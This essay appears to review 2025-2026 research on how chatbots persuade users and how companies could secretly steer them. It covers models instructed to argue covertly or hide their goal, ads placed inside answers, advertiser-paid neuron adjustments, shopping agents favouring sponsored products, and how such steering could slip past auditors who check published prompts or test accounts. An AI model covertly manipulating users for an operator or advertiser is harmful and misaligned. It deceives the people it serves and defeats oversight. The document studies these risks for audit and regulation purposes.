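Investigators can count how often TikTok shows the same video to different accounts. A chatbot writes each answer for one person in one conversation, so outsiders have no common set of items to compare. If two people ask about the same loan and get different advice, the reason might be their wording, what the chatbot remembers about them, chance, or a company's wish to sell the loan.

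A company can train a chatbot to favour certain arguments or products. It can also tell the chatbot to do so in the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation and that users normally don't see. Or it can sell advertisers a place in the answer. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), describes a case from May 2025, when Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the subject was so out of place. It would be much harder to notice a chatbot slightly favouring one side in response to a question about politics.

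### How much a conversation changes opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model was told to persuade the participant to accept a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

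One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group, and an earlier version moved them by 8.6. Conversation moved opinions about 3 points more than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. In a direct comparison the gap between them was 3.5 points, slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also deliberately trained for persuasion. A second model scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level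 with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points. This counts against the common fear that chatbots will persuade mainly by exploiting personal data, although the models had only a few facts about each participant, not years of private conversations. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked much better. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a company that trained a chatbot to persuade could unintentionally end up with one that misleads people.

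*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four further experiments, in which participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

#### Eight weeks of quiet steering

Participants in these studies were paid to discuss a subject that the researchers had chosen. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others had no such instruction, but some of their users had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

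The eight weeks of secret steering moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the secret steering would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by 21.

This comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. If that effect faded as fast as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is still four times the effect of the secret steering.

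The secret version rarely had an opportunity to raise basic income, and did so in about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The people who encountered it most weren't persuaded more than the rest, perhaps because a passing mention is a weak argument. Mentions had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

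Users also noticed the steering to some extent. Compared with the control group, they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that such reactions would discourage companies from steering users. But people didn't send significantly fewer messages or trust the chatbot less. They were being paid to use it, so this isn't a good test of whether they would have left.

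The study is good evidence that a hidden instruction alone cannot easily swing an election. But it tested only one restrained instruction on one subject, and it did not test a model trained to persuade.

### Steering people who ask for advice

Whenever someone asks a chatbot what to buy, it has a chance to influence the choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page and the others talked to one of five leading models.

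| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

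The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Putting sponsored books first in a chat made little difference, but instructing the model to persuade made a large difference with all five models.

Salvi and colleagues found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the others, by adding caveats or describing them flatly. This may explain why the labels and warning had so little effect. Customers can see from a "Sponsored" label which book the shop is promoting, but not that the chatbot has undersold the other books.

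The labels and warning reduced the advantage that persuasion had over neutral descriptions by about 6 points, or a sixth. The reduction wasn't statistically significant, but one of about 12 points is also within the margin of error. The researchers also tested the labelled version three weeks after the unlabelled one, on a new group of people.

The stakes were also low. More than 60% of participants in every group took a dollar when offered one instead of their book. People who care so little about which book they get are probably easier to steer than people choosing a mortgage.

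### What a label has to tell people

Lawmakers have mostly asked for labels that identify the writer as an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of label in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

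The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), even though nearly everyone believed the label. But older people responded somewhat less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews some earlier studies in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. These ratings don't measure whether people changed their minds, so they can be consistent with the results of studies that did measure this.

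An AI label adds even less in a conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that a campaign was supposedly using to promote a policy. In the group that saw no label, 98% to 99% knew they were talking to an AI. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in that group and by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent AI label.

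The researchers showed another group the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. Participants argued back more and thought worse of the campaign, although they weren't noticeably angrier.

Disclosure can weaken an influence, which is a more hopeful result than most experiments on nudges and targeted advertisements gave. It probably worked because people learned something specific that they didn't know. The design doesn't show which part of the disclosure mattered, and being told that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose may explain much of the effect. The effect could also wear off if people saw such notices every day.

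A campaign that discloses its instructions loses half of its persuasive effect and some of its reputation, so few will disclose them voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that disclosure also depends on what the operator chooses to report, so they want it to be binding and open to audit.

### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. In August it announced an expansion to 31 European countries, according to Kitson (2026) in *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries*.

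In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that answers "remain independent and unbiased". It also reports that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismiss them. The low dismissal rate is hard to interpret, because people also don't dismiss ads they haven't recognised as ads.

If OpenAI keeps its promise, the experiment with e-books suggests that its ads will have a modest effect, closer to that of listing sponsored books first than to that of telling the chatbot to sell them. The effect therefore depends largely on whether ads stay out of the answer itself, and companies have reasons to move them in. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about such ads, notes that an ad inside an answer may read more smoothly without a label and feel intrusive with one. A company that adjusted its chatbot to please users in the short term could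 end up hiding the advertising. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable, and some worried most about ads they wouldn't notice.

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes selling advertisers adjustments to a model's neurons, the small computing units inside it. The more an advertiser pays, the more neurons the platform adjusts and the more prominent the brand becomes in the model's answers. The design includes a penalty for making answers worse. The influence would lie in the adjusted neurons, so nobody would find the advertiser's name in the chatbot's instructions.

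### Which inspection tools carry over

An outsider can still ask a chatbot the same questions many times and compare the answers, much as researchers compare feeds using test accounts. Velez and colleagues argue that auditors can detect hidden persuasion because it has to show up in what a chatbot writes. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 everyday questions every month, and normally 5 of the answers mention universal basic income. If the company added a secret instruction as effective as the one in the experiment, the number would rise to about 34, and the auditor would easily notice. But if the company applied the instruction to only one user in fifty, the auditor would find between 5 and 6 such answers on average and notice nothing. New test accounts also lack the long history that a chatbot may use when it answers a regular user.

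Mistakes in a test can easily distort measurements of how chatbots handle sponsored products, and an auditor acting in good faith could publish the wrong result. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated another team's test of whether models recommend a sponsored flight that costs about twice as much as an alternative. A separate model graded the answers, but at first a limit on its output length cut it off before it produced a grade. As a result, the measured share of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original study had implied about 65% for one model. Another mistake made the models seem to disclose sponsorship nearly always, when they mostly concealed it.

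Published system prompts would let anyone check for instructions like the ones in these experiments, and Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of the prompts. But a system prompt doesn't show what the company has put into the model by training it or adjusting its neurons. The two versions of GPT-4o could have had identical instructions and still differed by 3.5 points. As with X's ranking code, someone would also have to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

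Developers can also test a model for manipulative behaviour before they release it. They can tell it to persuade people and measure the effect, or give it ordinary tasks and see whether it manipulates anyone unprompted. Neither test establishes how the model will behave after release. The five models in the e-book experiment were ordinary commercial ones that sold effectively when the researchers gave them new instructions, so good behaviour without such instructions offers limited reassurance. A high score for persuasion doesn't show how often the model will have an opportunity to manipulate people in everyday use.

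Tests that measure opinions may also miss effects on behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), telling the chatbot to use information raised support for a petition almost three times as much as other instructions did, but had a similar effect on how many people signed it. A developer who tested only for changes in opinion could misjudge which model is more dangerous.

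### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The reason given, according to Bruns, is that the DSA has no separate category for AI services and ChatGPT now includes search. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

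It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function are only some of its users, and that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, since the DSA covers risks from a service's "related systems". If the Commission or a court rejected that argument, someone who asked ChatGPT for advice about a loan might have more protection when it searched the web than when it didn't.

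Several DSA duties are poorly suited to chatbots. Search engines are exempt from Article 27, so the designation doesn't by itself oblige OpenAI to state the main parameters behind its recommendations. OpenAI must publish an archive of its advertisements, but if a model rewrote a sales pitch for every user, a single entry could not show what each user had read. Researchers gain a right to public data, but this is less useful here than on X because conversations are private. To study conversations, researchers would have to go through national authorities, which is slower, and would need very strong privacy safeguards because people tell chatbots things they would never post.

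Article 50 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* (Feleppa, 2026) reports that companies can be fined up to €15 million for breaching it, while *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that penalties for high-risk systems are on hold.

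The disclosure duty protects people from mistaking a machine for a person, which is worthwhile in itself, but evidence from Britain indicates that it does very little against persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest modelling the disclosures on the EU's rules for political advertising instead. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques could also apply to a chatbot if the harm were serious enough.

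### Agents that shop and filter for the user

AI agents carry out tasks for people, such as comparing prices, placing orders or sorting a feed. They could be a good defence against steering, because they can keep reading conditions and checking shops long after a person would tire.

In a study by Maier and colleagues, ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the expensive sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. Few people would remember to ask for a table, but an AI agent could do it for them every time.

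The test was easy, though, because there were only two flights and the model had both prices. A table would be less useful if the shop's chatbot left out the best option. In another test, the researchers told two older OpenAI models to promote payday lenders, and the models did so in all 200 conversations with users in financial trouble. Someone in that position may need advice not to borrow at all, which a comparison of lenders doesn't provide.

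An agent can also steer users toward a sponsor's products. Suppose it makes 200 purchases a year for someone, and in 5% of them it picks a sponsored product that costs €4 more than an equally good one. That person loses €40 a year and will probably never notice. Across 10 million users, the loss is €400 million a year.

Advertisers are already interested in AI agents. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that supply advertisements to them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a conflict in which publishers want agents to pass on their advertisements, agent companies gain nothing from doing so, and users would prefer not to see them. It considers sharing the revenue with agent companies as one solution. That would keep publishers in business, but agent companies would then be paid to show advertisements to their own users.

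#### Who controls the agent

In *Agentic AI* (2026), Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck look at what happened to earlier software that promised to act for users. Ad blockers worked well until Google redesigned the part of its Chrome browser that they relied on. Google cited security and speed. It didn't ban any blocker, but the new rules limited what blockers could do. The blocker uBlock Origin still works fully on Firefox, which kept the older design.

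Automated investment advisers had a legal duty to their clients, yet some earned money by placing clients in affiliated funds or holding their cash at low interest. Spam filters served users better and greatly improved their inboxes. But the large email companies took over filtering decisions that volunteers had once argued about in public, and a small sender whose messages disappear now has little chance of finding out why.

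Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern forming around the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to connect to shops, databases and other services. Anthropic released it in 2024 and later gave it to an industry foundation. Anyone can propose changes, but companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on the board that controls the budget and membership rules, and user groups have no seat. Most people's agents also run on a provider's servers. The provider decides which services the agents may reach, and only the provider can read the record of what they did.

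Four cases are too few to show that agents will follow the same pattern. The protocol is open, so people can run their own agents and connect them to services of their choice, which was never possible with Facebook's ranking system. But few people are likely to do this unless somebody makes it as easy as using a hosted agent.

One advantage of agents is that auditors can directly observe what they buy, whereas a test account on TikTok can't show whether a video changes anybody's behaviour. An auditor could give an agent 1,000 shopping tasks, randomly decide which products are sponsored, and measure how much more often the agent buys a product when it is sponsored. This test would catch steering whether it came from training, instructions or payment, provided that the agent treated the auditor as an ordinary customer and the auditor's sponsorship resembled the real deals.

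Gamba and colleagues also want outside access to agents' records and a legal duty to users like the one financial advisers owe their clients. The duty would be hard to enforce without the records, since a customer who had paid €4 too much could not show why her agent chose that product.
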